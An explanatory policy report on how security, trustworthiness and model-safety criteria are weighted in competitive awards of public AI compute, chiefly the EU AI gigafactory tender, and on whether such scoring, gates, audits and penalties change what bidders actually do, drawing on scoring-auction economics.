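# Do safety criteria in competitive awards of public compute change what bidders do?

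## What is a competitive award of public compute, and where can safety enter it?

In a competitive award of public compute, applicants compete for public money to build AI computing capacity or for time on AI processors paid for with public money. "Compute" means processing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics that also suit the arithmetic behind AI. Training a large model can require thousands of GPUs for weeks, which few universities or young companies can afford. Several governments therefore pay for capacity and award it by competition.

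Some of those governments ask competitors about security, safety or "trustworthiness", either as a condition of entry or as a scored criterion. They hope that a company that wants the award will run its systems more carefully, but it may only write a better bid. Telling these apart requires attention to who is bidding, what they are bidding for, and at which stage of the competition the safety requirement applies.

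### Competitions to build and competitions to use

Competitions to build and run computing centres attract cloud companies, data-centre operators and investors. South Korea held one in 2025, which the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) describes. The science ministry committed about 1.46 trillion won (around $1.1 billion) to 13,000 GPUs. After a month of public bidding, proposal assessments and on-site inspections, it chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to run them. More than 10,000 of the chips serve government-led projects, and the three companies keep the rest for their own operations. The EU's tender for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced in July, is a much larger competition of this sort. (EuroHPC JU is the joint undertaking through which the EU and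 participating countries pay for supercomputers.)

Model developers and researchers enter competitions for processor time. In the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed that July, applicants asked for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so the largest request equals about 160 chips running continuously for a year. The call offered no money and 8 million GPU hours in total, enough for five projects of the largest size.

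One programme can contain both. Once the Korean centres are running, universities, institutes and companies apply for time on them, and officials allocate it by proposal quality and project priority.

A safety question that makes sense for an operator may be pointless for a researcher. The operator controls the building, the network, the staff and the list of users, but usually has no role in developing the models that those users train. On Isambard-AI, for example, the university controls access to the machine, but a research group decides what its model learns and how to test it.

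### The stages of an award

Public purchasing in Europe follows a fairly standard sequence of checks. The same sequence also helps describe other awards, though competitions for processor time often merge or skip steps.

The buyer usually starts by excluding bidders with a disqualifying past, such as a conviction for fraud or corruption. EU law also allows a buyer to exclude a company whose serious or persistent failures on an earlier public contract led to early termination or damages. A safety requirement at this stage can cover only conduct serious enough to be on official record. It does give companies one incentive to improve, because an excluded company can regain its place by paying compensation, cooperating with investigators and making concrete changes to its technology, organisation or staff.

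Eligibility rules determine who may take part, by country, legal form or type of project. The UK call, for instance, admitted only UK-based applicants. A buyer can include a safety requirement in these rules as a gate, a condition that excludes bids that fail it and gives no points to bids that pass. A current security certificate is a typical example. A gate gives companies that fall just short of the requirement a reason to meet it. Companies that far exceed it gain nothing from their extra effort, and companies that fall far short may not bid.

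Selection on capacity tests whether the bidder could do the job. For the EU gigafactory tender, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires an average yearly turnover above €200 million and experience with a data centre of at least five megawatts. A buyer could similarly require experienced security staff or a record of running secure sites. Bidders often provide little proof at this stage. They commonly start with a signed declaration, and the EU rules for national buyers require the authority to collect up-to-date certificates only from the intended winner, so a losing bidder's declaration may never be checked.

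The buyer then scores eligible bids on the award criteria and ranks them. A safety requirement at this stage can reward a company for going beyond the minimum. Each criterion normally has a nominal weight, which is its share of the total score. It may also have a minimum threshold, which works much like a pass/fail requirement because a bid that scores below it is eliminated.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers purchases by national and local authorities, puts three limits on award criteria that matter for safety:

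- Buyers must publish the weights in advance, or at least the order of importance where weighting is impossible.
- Criteria must relate to the works, supplies or services under that contract. A buyer can score how a company will secure this data centre, but has little room to score whether it is a responsible company in general.
- Buyers must word their specifications so that they can effectively verify what bidders claim, and must verify it in case of doubt.

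Verification is difficult in competitions to build a centre, because the centre does not exist yet. An evaluator can do little more than check a bidder's record and judge whether its plan is credible.

Competitions for processor time are often much looser. The UK call has four assessment criteria, one of which covers ethical or responsible research, including how applicants will manage it. Applicants review each other's proposals. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), each reviewer comments on every criterion but gives a single rating of one to five stars, so the ethics answer has no weight of its own. A proposal must meet all four criteria to earn five stars but can earn three by meeting most of them. Answers about "trusted research", which the *AIRR compute opportunity* from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, links to due diligence on collaborators,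 are not scored. Two other European bodies do not list safety among their main criteria. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives up to five points each for scientific, computational and institutional readiness. EuroHPC JU judges requests for AI computing time on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation.

After the award, contract conditions can make a winner's promises binding. They can require the winner to report security incidents, admit auditors or exclude certain users, provided that the buyer announced the conditions beforehand. Conditions can also be undemanding. UK winners accept UKRI's terms by logging in to the portal. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*, users at its smaller AI centres commit, among other things, to acknowledge the resource in publications, help at dissemination events and file a report. Sovereign AI's *Offer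 Beyond Investment* describes a UK government scheme for start-ups in which companies undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. The scheme's four assessment criteria concern strategic relevance, growth, technical quality and need for compute.

Audit is the last stage and the only one where somebody can compare what a winner promised with what it does. How much this comparison matters depends on what the auditor examines and the consequences of a bad result. In the EU gigafactory tender, public payments start only after a technical audit of the finished centre. A buyer could likewise withhold money until testers had tried to break in.

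### Four meanings of trustworthiness

Requirements on safety often come under the single word "trustworthiness", which covers at least four separate things.

Information security protects data and software from theft and tampering by controlling access, promptly fixing known flaws and monitoring for intruders. In AI, the most valuable target is often a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Physical security protects the site and its hardware from intruders, sabotage, fire and power loss.

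Model safety concerns the behaviour of the AI system itself, including whether it does what its developers intended, whether it will help someone build a weapon, and whether anyone tested for this before release. Legal compliance means meeting duties that already bind the company, such as those under data protection law, copyright law and, in Europe, the AI Act.

A bidder can be strong on one kind of safety and weak on another. A data centre with armed guards may run unpatched software, and a company with faultless data-protection records may never have tested its model for dangerous abilities. Official language tends to group these kinds of safety together. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), for example, promises that AI from the new centres will follow EU standards on "data protection, safety, security and ethics". When a scored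 item is that broad, two bidders can earn the same marks for different strengths, and the total doesn't show which kind of safety the buyer has paid for.

Sovereignty is another aim, and means that domestic entities control the infrastructure under domestic law. In March 2026 the KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, asked for the gigafactory competition to exclude consortia in which non-European cloud providers hold a dominant or controlling position. That rule would exclude bidders based on who controls them, regardless of how good their security is.

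The two aims overlap in one case. A foreign government may be able to compel a company under its jurisdiction to hand over a customer's confidential data, and good engineering alone may not prevent that. But domestic ownership does not protect against a stolen password or affect how a model behaves.

The distinction may soon matter more in European tenders. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a procurement law to replace three directives (Jones Day, *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, 2026). Under the proposal, quality would count for at least 30% of the score unless the buyer justified another approach. Quality would include security, resilience and European preference, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* (2026). Unless the final law divides up that share, a buyer could give much of it to European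 preference and leave little for security.

### How a criterion can matter, and what would show it

Forgotten accounts are an easy way in for attackers, so suppose a buyer awards points to bidders that close the accounts of departing staff within a day. Company A has done this for years, while Company B takes a month.

The points may tip the contract to A. The public's data would then sit with the more careful company, even though neither company had changed. This is a selection effect, because the criterion favors firms that were already better. To establish it, A's system logs from before the tender must already show prompt closure, and a recount of the scores without the criterion must produce a different winner.

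B may instead read the tender documents and fix its procedure before it bids. This is a behavioural effect, a change of practice made to win or keep the award. It would appear as a fall in B's closing times between publication of the criterion and the deadline, with no similar fall among comparable companies that could not bid. It would be worth measuring closing times again a year later, because a company can improve its practice for an inspection and then relapse.

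A behavioural effect can also begin after the award, when the contract obliges the winner to close accounts within a day. The winner's behaviour would then diverge from the runner-up's only after the contract is signed. Comparing companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost is fairer than comparing all winners with all losers, which would mislead because the winners were probably better to start with.

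The UK call allows an even better comparison. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and uses partial randomisation to choose among those in the middle tier, so chance separates some winners from some losers of similar merit. If those winners later handled their models more carefully than the losers, the award would be the likely cause. But the effect could come from the processor time rather than the conditions attached to it, because a group with more processor time does different work. Comparing the two groups also would not show what applicants changed in order to apply, because both had answered the same ethics question.

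The widest effect would be on companies that lose or never bid. B might lose, study the feedback and improve for the next round. A supplier that has never seen the tender might tighten its procedures because A now demands it. To show this effect, a researcher would need to find that such companies improve more in countries or industries with these competitions than elsewhere. This is the hardest of the effects to establish, because a new cybersecurity law or a well-publicised attack can lead all companies to improve at the same time.

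A bidder may also box-tick, producing the documents that earn points while its practice stays as it would have been anyway. For example, B writes a policy that requires closure within a day, earns the points and still takes a month. Testing for this requires the documents, the score, and a measure of practice that the bidder did not write, such as system logs or the result of an unannounced check. In box-ticking, the documents and score improve, but practice does no better than at similar companies outside the competition. The comparison is needed because security may be improving or slipping everywhere for other reasons.

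By the strict definition, A ticked a box too, because it only wrote down its existing habits. But its documents were true, and they helped the buyer tell A from B. The harm comes when B can produce equally good documents. A full test therefore checks both whether practice changed and whether bidders with higher scores had better practice.

The buyer cannot answer either question from scores alone. If every bidder earns full marks for closing accounts, the criterion's effective weight, which depends on how far bidders' scores differ, is zero, and it has no influence on the ranking. Every company may have repaired its procedures in order to compete, which would be about the best result the buyer could hope for, or they may all have bought the same template from the same consultant. The score sheets would be identical in both cases, so the buyer would need the logs to tell which had happened.

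## How much does security count in tenders to build public AI computing centres?

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out the full scoring formula for the EU's AI gigafactory tender, so anyone can compare what a bidder gains from better security with what it gains from a lower price or more chips. The award criterion that names security is worth 3 of the 100 points. Full marks on it earn a bidder 1.2 points more than a bare pass.

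Security earns few points in these tenders, though they could decide a close contest. A bidder might earn them by improving its security or by describing it more skilfully. Its choice depends on what evidence evaluators see, what terms bind the winner and how badly the bidder needs public money.

### What the EU is buying

The winning consortia will finance, build and run the centres. Public authorities will buy a share of the computing time, much as a large corporate customer would. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy it jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

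The tender consists of two separate competitions, called lots. Lot 1 is for four medium-sized centres, each with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 75,000 in Phase 2. Lot 2 is for three large centres, which start at 40,000 and grow to 100,000. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip from 2022. One of NVIDIA's newer Rubin processors counts as 7.27, so a large centre would need fewer than 14,000 of them to reach its full size. The EU's current budget covers Phase 1, but Phase 2 depends on the budget that starts in 2028.

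Lot 2 closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU extended Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their national budget procedures. Lot 1 bidders will have had 27 weeks from the tender's publication, compared with 18 for Lot 2. The extra nine weeks help a company that wants to change its practices as well as its bid documents.

The buyers have published no scores and treat tenders as confidential, but at least one group of bidders has announced itself. In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton had teamed up. Nokia's Mikko Hautala said that "Europe's AI ambitions depend on infrastructure it can trust". So at least one bidder thinks trust is worth advertising, but this does not show that the tender changed how any of the five firms protects its systems.

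### How fifteen marks become three points

Evaluators first give each bid a quality score, X1:

X1 = 0.4 × technical quality + 0.2 × potential impact + 0.4 × financial feasibility

They then add a score for scale and services, X2, and one for price, X3:

Final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

Every component is scored from 0 to 100. Here, "marks" are what evaluators award on a single item, and "points" are what counts toward the final score.

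Technical quality makes up 20% of the final score, and each technical mark is worth 0.2 points. "Quality of service, including security/cybersecurity and trustworthiness" carries 15 marks, or 3 points. Bids need at least 9 of those marks to stay in the competition, so every remaining bid has at least 1.8 points and bidders compete only for the other 1.2.

The same calculation for other items shows where security stands:

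| Item | Points in the final score | Points above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing time | 25 | 25 (no minimum) |
| Number of chips | 12.5 | 10 |
| Range and quality of services | 12.5 | 12.5 (no minimum) |
| Financial plan and budget | 8 | 3 |
| EU added value, including sovereignty | 6 | 2.5 |
| Quality of service, including security | 3 | 1.2 |
| Performance on AI benchmarks | 3 | 1 |
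| Sustainability and energy efficiency | 2 | 1 |
| Supply chain security | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The cheapest bid gets 100 marks for price. Any other bid gets 100 multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own. Prices are per unit of chip performance, so a bidder with faster chips can charge more per hour for the same marks. If the lowest price is €2.00, a rival that asks €2.10 gets 95.2 marks and loses 1.2 points. All else equal, a bidder with full marks on the security item could charge 5% more than a lowest-priced rival that barely passed it, and still tie. The possible increase is larger for bids further above the lowest price. A bidder that already charges double the lowest price could raise its own by almost 11% before it lost another 1.2 points.

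That 5% would be worth roughly €20 million of processor time over five years for a large centre, or €10 million for a medium-sized one. In Phase 1 the EU and the host country will together spend at least €400 million on a large centre if its equipment budget is big enough, and the price determines how much computing time they get for it. The price also becomes the baseline for Phase 2, when the sums could be several times larger. So a bidder that could raise its mark from 9 to 15 for a few million euros would have a good reason to do it. If a better description earned the same marks, the bidder would have an even better reason to hire someone to write one.

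A bidder could also gain points by offering more chips. In Phase 2 of Lot 2, it would need 24,000 extra H100-equivalents, or about 3,300 Rubin processors, to gain 1.2 points. In Lot 1, where each extra chip earns more points, it would need 6,000 H100-equivalents, or about 825 Rubins. Points for scale stop at 100,000 H100-equivalents in Lot 1 and 200,000 in Lot 2, so a bidder already at the limit would have to gain points on other criteria.

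Price can easily outweigh security. A bid that costs 50% more than the cheapest loses 8.3 points, about seven times the most it can gain on the security item. Price can even outweigh the whole quality assessment. The minimum thresholds add up to 60 marks in each of the assessment's three parts, so bids that meet them have an X1 between 60 and 100 and can differ by at most 20 points on quality.

The item can separate bidders by at most 1.2 points, and the actual gap may be smaller because evaluators may give similar marks. If every serious bidder gets 12 or 13 out of 15, the item separates them by at most 0.2 points.

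However, a single point could matter a good deal if two consortia in one country are competing for a single place. This may happen because a bid can win only if its host country has money for it. Once higher-ranked bids have used up that country's budget, the remaining bids there cannot win, whatever their score.

Two other items also cover security. Evaluators consider the protection of sites and data under "objectives and technical quality", which has 8 marks. Supply chain security has another 8, but much of that item concerns whether the chips will arrive on time and at a stable price. Counting every mark in all three items as security would give 31 marks, or 6.2 points, of which 2.6 lie above the minimum thresholds. The true figure is lower, because all three items also cover other things.

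### What the evaluators will read

EuroHPC JU lists twelve elements for evaluators to consider under the 15-mark item. Three concern ordinary service, such as user support and the experience of the support team. The other nine concern security, including encryption, backups, separate environments for sensitive work and the screening of users. The list gives no weights, and the threshold of 9 applies to the total, so a bidder can make up for mediocre security with excellent user support.

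Bidders' evidence on security is mostly descriptive. The application form requires a "description" of security measures, trustworthiness measures, security protocols and screening, within a 300-page limit for the whole application, including land, power, cooling and finance. Five to seven technical experts assess the technical and impact sections and check the figures for scale and price. They must have expertise relevant to the call, but the rules don't require any of them to be a security specialist. A separate pool of three to six experts assesses financial viability.

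Some of the material bidders have to provide is more concrete, such as a site security plan with drawings, staffing levels and the procedures of their security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions. They should also have tested how fast they can recover data and how much they would lose. A company with existing data centres could answer from experience, but a new company, or an established one planning a new design, can only describe what it intends to do.

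The best-known piece of evidence is certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To get the certificate, an organisation must show an outside auditor that it identifies its risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its controls. The certificate does not prove that the organisation could stop a skilled attacker. To meet the tender's minimum, a bidder needs either the certificate or certification "in progress" with a dated plan.

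This minimum may change bidders' behaviour modestly, because a company without a certificate has to start the certification process or at least schedule it. Large cloud and data-centre companies commonly hold a certificate already, so the minimum changes nothing for them. Evaluators can give more marks for a mature security system than for a new one, since maturity is one of the twelve elements. But there is no published scale showing how many more, so a bidder cannot easily judge whether finishing certification before the deadline would be worthwhile.

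Legal compliance is a weak incentive for a different reason. Evaluators consider compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and NIS2 (the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services, including cloud and data-centre providers). These laws bind the companies whether they bid or not. Marks for compliance can reward a bidder that prepared early or explains itself clearly, but they add little to what the bidder already had to do.

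The guidance on sustainability looks as if it came from a different tender. One of its measures is power usage effectiveness, the electricity that the whole site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A value of 1.10 means that cooling and other overheads add 10%. The bands are:

| Power usage effectiveness | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1.10 or less | Excellent |
| 1.10–1.15 | Good |
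| 1.15–1.25 | Acceptable |
| Above 1.25 | Poor |

This measure accounts for a quarter of the sustainability item, or half a point in the final score. The other three quarters cover water use, renewable energy, power contracts, cooling and heat reuse, and flexibility towards the grid, each with its own share and ratings. For power contracts, the guidance rates a signed multi-year agreement as excellent, a term sheet as good, a memorandum of understanding as acceptable and having nothing as poor. It therefore rates a commitment above an intention for power contracts, but puts both on the same side of the minimum for the security certificate.

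A forecast of 1.10 is only a promise until the centre is built, but an engineer can see in advance which improvement would move the design into a better band, and an auditor can later check the forecast against the meters. A promise of "comprehensive security protocols" gives the engineer no target, and an auditor would struggle to show that it had been broken.

Energy is easier to score than security because data-centre operators agree on how to measure energy overhead, while no single number measures how hard a site is to break into. That explains the lack of an overall security figure, but not the lack of any scoring bands, since parts of security, such as the time needed to restore a system, can be measured.

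The tender rewards past conduct in one place. Consortium governance, experience and know-how carry 12 marks, or 2.4 points, and bidders must submit verifiable documents about comparable facilities they have built or run. These documents should cover scale, role, "performance outcomes" and, where possible, confirmation from clients. An evaluator could count security among the performance outcomes, but the list does not mention breaches, audit findings or how quickly the bidder fixed known flaws, and a bidder with a poor record has no reason to volunteer it.

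### Sovereignty counts for more

"EU added value", which includes strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty, is worth 6 points, twice as many as the item that includes security. Counting only points above the minimum thresholds, the ratio is about the same, 2.5 to 1.2. Evaluators reward European software and hardware, data storage within the EU, and operation by staff in the EU under European control.

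The security item also covers sovereignty, since four of its nine elements refer specifically to foreign laws or users from outside the EU. For example, evaluators judge whether measures against cyber risks are adequate, "notably" for risks that arise from the laws of other countries. A bidder could therefore improve its security mark by changing its legal structure or the location of its administrators, without making its network any harder to break into. The legal risk is real, but under this scoring a consortium with a limited budget has more reason to spend on legal work than on intrusion detection.

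Some sovereignty rules are pass/fail requirements. The coordinator that leads each consortium must be under EU control, and the centre must be in an EU country. Bidders may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. Companies from a long list of countries, including the United States, may take part, and foreign cloud providers may supply technology or become major customers.

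A big cloud company may rent part of a centre as an "anchor customer", run its own services there and sell them to its own users. EuroHPC JU exempts those services from the sovereignty and data-residency conditions that apply to the rest of the centre. The operator still has to prevent leaks and unauthorised access in the underlying infrastructure, but the anchor customer is responsible for how it governs data inside its own partition.

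So the security that evaluators score may cover only part of the centre's activity. The size of that part is hard to predict because the specifications set no numerical limit on anchor customers' share, though they do require a bidder that relies on a few large customers to present a dated plan for attracting others. The exemption makes commercial sense because a centre that costs billions needs paying customers from the start, and the companies that can fill it fastest are mostly not European.

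The exemption does not cover user screening. The operator must screen requests for access to the entire centre, including capacity that an anchor customer resells, "without exception". If an agreement with an entity from outside the EU might raise concerns about European security or strategic interests, it first needs approval from a Public Governance Body made up of the Commission and the funding states. This is probably the most concrete security duty in the tender, because it governs who may use the chips anywhere in the centre and gives a specific body the power to refuse.

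### Model safety as a product feature

The safety of AI models counts towards the score separately, through the services that a centre offers to public users. X2 includup to 12.5 points for these services. Half of the points are for raw computing power and development tools, and the other 6.25 are for ready-made AI services, aimed mainly at public administrations and smaller companies.

Evaluators of the ready-made services look at five features of the models on offer and three "trust and regulatory services": guardrails (software that blocks prohibited requests or answers), safety compliance tools and auditing mechanisms that align with the AI Act. EuroHPC JU does not divide the marks among these eight items. If evaluators weighted them equally, the three trust and regulatory services would together be worth 2.3 points, almost double what bidders can gain by scoring above the minimum on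 the security item.

Evaluators judge the services on completeness, ease of use and strategic alignment, but not on whether the guardrails work. A bidder could therefore be rewarded generously just for supplying a product, and a tool that an amateur could get around might score as well as one that had withstood months of expert attack.

The tools also don't reach the users whose models matter most for safety. A company that trains a very large model will typically rent processors directly and install its own software, so it doesn't need the ready-made services. Nothing in the scoring gives the operator a reason to ask whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. The AI Act puts duties on some of these developers, but those duties apply wherever they train. The specifications direct user screening at foreign influence and strategic interests rather than model safety, which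 it might naturally have covered.

A consortium could therefore get full marks for model safety without affecting how anybody develops a model. The tender may still do some good, since a town council that would never have bought guardrails may use them if they come with the service. But this only changes what the council can buy and adds a product to what the bidder offers.

### How much can the money demand?

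EuroHPC JU estimates that each centre will cost at least €4–5 billion. In Phase 1 the EU offers €100 million for a medium-sized centre and €200 million for a large one, and the host country, alone or with others, must at least match it. With the minimum match, this public money would pay for 4–5% of a medium-sized centre and 8–10% of a large one. The public share of Phase 1 costs would be somewhat higher, because the estimate covers a complete centre and Phase 1 builds only part of it.

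The EU's contribution also cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networks and essential software but not the building. To receive the full €200 million, a consortium has to spend about €1.2 billion on this equipment.

Phase 2 could bring up to €400 million more from the EU for a medium-sized centre and €800 million more for a large one. But the EU's contribution is capped at a share of equipment spending, so a large centre could receive the full €1 billion over both phases only if it spent €5.9 billion on equipment, which is more than the estimated cost of the whole centre. For a €5 billion centre, the EU could pay at most €850 million, even if the entire budget went on equipment.

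Most of the planned investment in the EU's AI gigafactories is still hypothetical. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) contrasts the headline figure of €30 billion with a firm EU commitment of around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Nearly all the rest has to come from industry or from a budget that the EU has yet to adopt.

The public gets computing time in return for its money, so the winner gains only the profit on that sale and the benefit of having a reliable customer. If meeting a security condition cost more than that, a rational company would not bid.

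A reliable public customer may still be worth a lot to a bidder. EuroHPC JU expects public purchases to reduce investors' risk and help attract more than €20 billion of private money. If a bank will lend to a consortium only once a government has signed a five-year contract, a contribution of 5% can determine whether the centre gets built, and the consortium would accept demanding conditions. A consortium that already had enough customers and cash might build the same centre without the public contract, so it would have little reason to accept conditions it disliked.

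Financial feasibility is worth 20 points in the tender, and evaluators give higher marks to bidders that have already secured private funding and customers. This makes sense for a buyer worried that centres will be left unfinished, but it also means the public has the least leverage over the bidders most likely to win.

### What binds the winner

Public buyers may have more leverage over a company after the award because of how they pay. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that EU law allowed two forms of support, up-front money for equipment and payment for computing time. In answers it gave before the tender, EuroHPC JU still planned to let bidders choose between them, but the final tender offers only payment for computing time. Payments start when the centre is ready and continue for five years, so the buyers still have money to withhold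 during that time.

Bidders must therefore finance construction without public payments. KI Bundesverband had asked that member states be allowed to pay as construction milestones were met, which it considered standard for projects of this size and likely to broaden participation. Earlier payment would help smaller companies compete, but it would give the public less power over the winning bidder.

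That power is useful for security only if the contract connects the two. By submitting a bid, a consortium accepts a model framework contract and a service-level agreement. EuroHPC JU leaves the detail of service levels and penalties to those documents, but the specifications already fix several consequences:

- Besides the technical audit before the first payment, there is another for the expansion in Phase 2.
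- The Public Governance Body monitors who uses the centre and how the operator screens them. It may suggest further measures, and it must authorise major changes of ownership or purpose.
- If the coordinator comes under the control of an ineligible country, the buyers may have to terminate the contract.
- A bidder that gave false information risks a financial penalty or exclusion from future tenders.
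- Later phases depend on whether the consortium has met the objectives and obligations in its contract.

The first audit checks that the centre has the promised equipment and can start work. The specifications do not list a test of the centre's defences, a right to examine security logs or a deduction from payments after a breach. Unless the contract itself includes such terms, an operator could pass the audit with the right number of chips and an untested security plan. The penalty for false information applies to a bidder that claims a certificate it does not have, but it is little help against a vague promise, which can hardly be false.

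Penalties for non-delivery seem more certain. EuroHPC JU wrote in its early answers, which the official documents override, that failure to complete the agreed project would likely lead to penalties or even termination. An operator that built everything on time and then ran it carelessly would still have completed the project.

The link to Phase 2 is the most promising of these provisions. The EU's possible contribution to the expansion is four times its contribution to Phase 1. If the contractual objectives include measured security, an operator would have an incentive worth several hundred million euros to keep its systems secure after the evaluation. Objectives that cover only chips and uptime would give it the same incentive to concentrate on those instead.

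### The American alternative

The United States briefly planned to attach security conditions to leases of federal land rather than to funding. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, told the defence and energy departments to find federal sites for large AI data centres and lease them to companies through competitions. The companies would pay for construction and get land, help with permits and a quicker route to electricity, which can be harder to obtain than capital.

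Applicants were to submit proposed security measures, and the departments had to consider safety and security when choosing the winners, though the order gave these factors no numerical weight. The planned leases were more demanding. Tenants would have had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including the security of model weights. They would also have had to cooperate with the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing advanced models, on research and evaluations of models they developed or ran at the site.

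In the American case, the tenant was responsible for the safety of the models themselves, whereas the EU tender scores a tool that the operator offers to others. The American government probably also had more leverage. A gigafactory bidder might replace a 5% public contribution by borrowing a little more, but a company short of power and permits cannot replace a suitable site that way.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before the departments had awarded any leases under it, so it is not known whether companies would have changed their practice to get a site.

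## When should a scored criterion change what a bidder does?

A security criterion should change a bidder's practice if the points are worth more than the improvement costs and the buyer can tell whether the improvement happened. Economists have studied both conditions in the theory of scoring auctions, in which the buyer publishes a formula, bidders offer a price and a level of quality, and the highest score wins. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) points out that EU law in effect requires this format for buyers that look beyond the lowest price, because they have to publish their weights.

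### What a point is worth

American highway authorities run a simple version called "A+B bidding", which 38 states used for large projects by 2003. A builder offers a price and a number of days, and the authority adds a fixed sum to the price for each day the work will hold up traffic. If that sum is $50,000, a builder should finish a day sooner if doing so costs $30,000, but not if it costs $70,000.

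The economist Yeon-Koo Che set out the general model in 1993, and Asker and Cantillon extended it to companies whose costs differ in several ways at once. The score is the value of quality, in euros, minus the price:

Score = V(q) − p

Here q is the quality offered, V(q) is its value under the buyer's formula, and p is the price. Supplying the quality costs the bidder C(q), so its profit if it wins is p − C(q). To reach some target score S, it can charge p = V(q) − S, which makes its profit:

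V(q) − C(q) − S

Since S is fixed, the bidder earns most by maximizing V(q) − C(q). It therefore adds quality until another point would cost as much to provide as it could add to the price. If it stopped earlier, it could add a point, raise its price by the point's full value, keep the same score and earn more.

Suppose a tender offers ten security points, each of which offsets €1 million of price in the scoring. Earning q points costs a bidder €0.125 million times q², so each point costs more than the one before. The fourth costs €0.875 million and the fifth €1.125 million, so the bidder stops at four. It spends €2 million on the four points, charges €4 million more than it otherwise could, and gains €2 million.

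Tougher competition doesn't change the four points. Strong rivals raise the score the bidder has to reach, and the bidder responds by cutting its price. A buyer that wants more security has to make each point worth more or make security cheaper to supply.

A low weight still has some effect in this model. If each point were worth only €0.25 million, the bidder would supply one point. But many real improvements can't be made in small steps. If a €3 million monitoring system earns a company only two points worth €1 million each, the company won't buy it.

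The model also assumes that a bidder pays for quality only if it wins. That is reasonable for guards at a site that does not exist yet, but a company that overhauls its procedures before the deadline pays whether it wins or loses. If it has a one-in-four chance of winning, a point worth €1 million to it if it wins has an expected value of €0.25 million, so the bidder in the example would supply one point instead of four. It would supply more if the improvements also helped it win other customers.

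Some buyers say they care about quality without publishing how much, which economists call a beauty contest. Bidders then have to guess what an improvement is worth. Asker and Cantillon compared beauty contests with published formulas that reflected the buyer's real preferences. In the formats where they could make the comparison, the beauty contest was never better for the buyer, and in one it was worse. A single scored item can have the same problem. For example, the gigafactory security item lists twelve elements without weights.

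A buyer may also have good reason to set a low weight. Che showed that a buyer can gain by announcing a lower weight on quality than it really holds. A high weight increases the advantage of a company that can supply quality cheaply, and the company keeps part of that advantage as profit.

### The price of a false claim

Asker and Cantillon say that all their results depend on the "essential assumption" that quality is contractible, meaning that buyer and supplier can put it in an enforceable contract. A completion date easily meets this condition, but a description of how a company intends to protect a network usually doesn't.

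If the buyer in the example scores only claims and never checks them, a bidder can claim all ten points and deliver nothing. It can then charge €10 million more without spending anything extra, so it gains €8 million more than it would by honestly supplying four points.

Now suppose that an auditor has a 5% chance of catching the lie. The bidder compares a certain €2 million from honesty with €10 million minus 5% of the penalty. Honesty pays at least as well only if the penalty reaches €160 million. In general:

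Minimum penalty = (gain from lying − gain from honesty) ÷ chance of detection

| Chance of detection | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|
| 5% | €160 million |
| 20% | €40 million |
| 50% | €16 million |
| 100% | €8 million |

A buyer would struggle to collect €160 million over a €10 million advantage. A court might find the sum disproportionate, and a company set up for a single project might go bankrupt before paying. Better inspection is usually more practical. At a 50% chance of detection, the required penalty falls to €16 million, which the buyer could probably withhold from its payments. In a larger tender, such as the one for gigafactories, raising a security score from a bare pass to full marks is worth about €20 million to a large centre. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty for a bluff that costs the bidder nothing might have to reach €400 million.

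Weak enforcement can still produce some security if the penalty grows with the shortfall. Suppose the bidder pays €10 million for each missing point, with the same 5% chance of detection, so each missing point costs it €0.5 million on average. It still claims ten points, because each false point brings in €1 million, but it delivers two, because the first two cost less to supply than to fake. At €20 million per missing point, it no longer gains by exaggerating, so it again claims only the four points it delivers.

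### Gates and points

Asker and Cantillon prove that a buyer does better on average by scoring bids with a formula that reflects its real preferences than by setting a pass/fail requirement and then letting bidders compete on price alone.

Suppose supplying q points costs a careful company €62,500 × q² and a careless company four times as much. Their other costs are equal, and each point is really worth €1 million to the buyer.

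| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| With points: supplies | 8 points | 2 points |
| With points: value minus cost | €4 million | €1 million |
| With a gate at 4 points: supplies | 4 points | 4 points |
| With a gate at 4 points: value minus cost | €3 million | €0 |

The careful company wins under either system, and has to offer the buyer only slightly more than its rival could. The buyer therefore gains about €1 million under the points system and nothing under the gate. Under the points system, the buyer also gets eight points of security instead of four.

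The comparison is less one-sided if the goal is to get companies to change. The gate moves the careless company from two points to four, if it still bids. The careful company's costs may be low because it already has most of the measures in place. If so, the buyer gets eight points without changing what any company does.

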